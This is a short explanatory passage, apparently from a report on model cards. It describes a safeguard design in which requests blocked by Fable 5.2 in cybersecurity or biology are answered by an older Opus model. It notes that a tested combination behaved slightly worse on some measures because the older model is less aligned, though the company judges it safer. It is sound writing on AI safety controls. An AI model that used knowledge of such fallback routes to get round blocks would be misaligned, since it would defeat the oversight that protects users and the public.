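The cards disclose one side effect of blocking requests that error rates would not show. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic tested a similar arrangement for Opus 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and found the combination behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because the older model is less well aligned. The company still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm.
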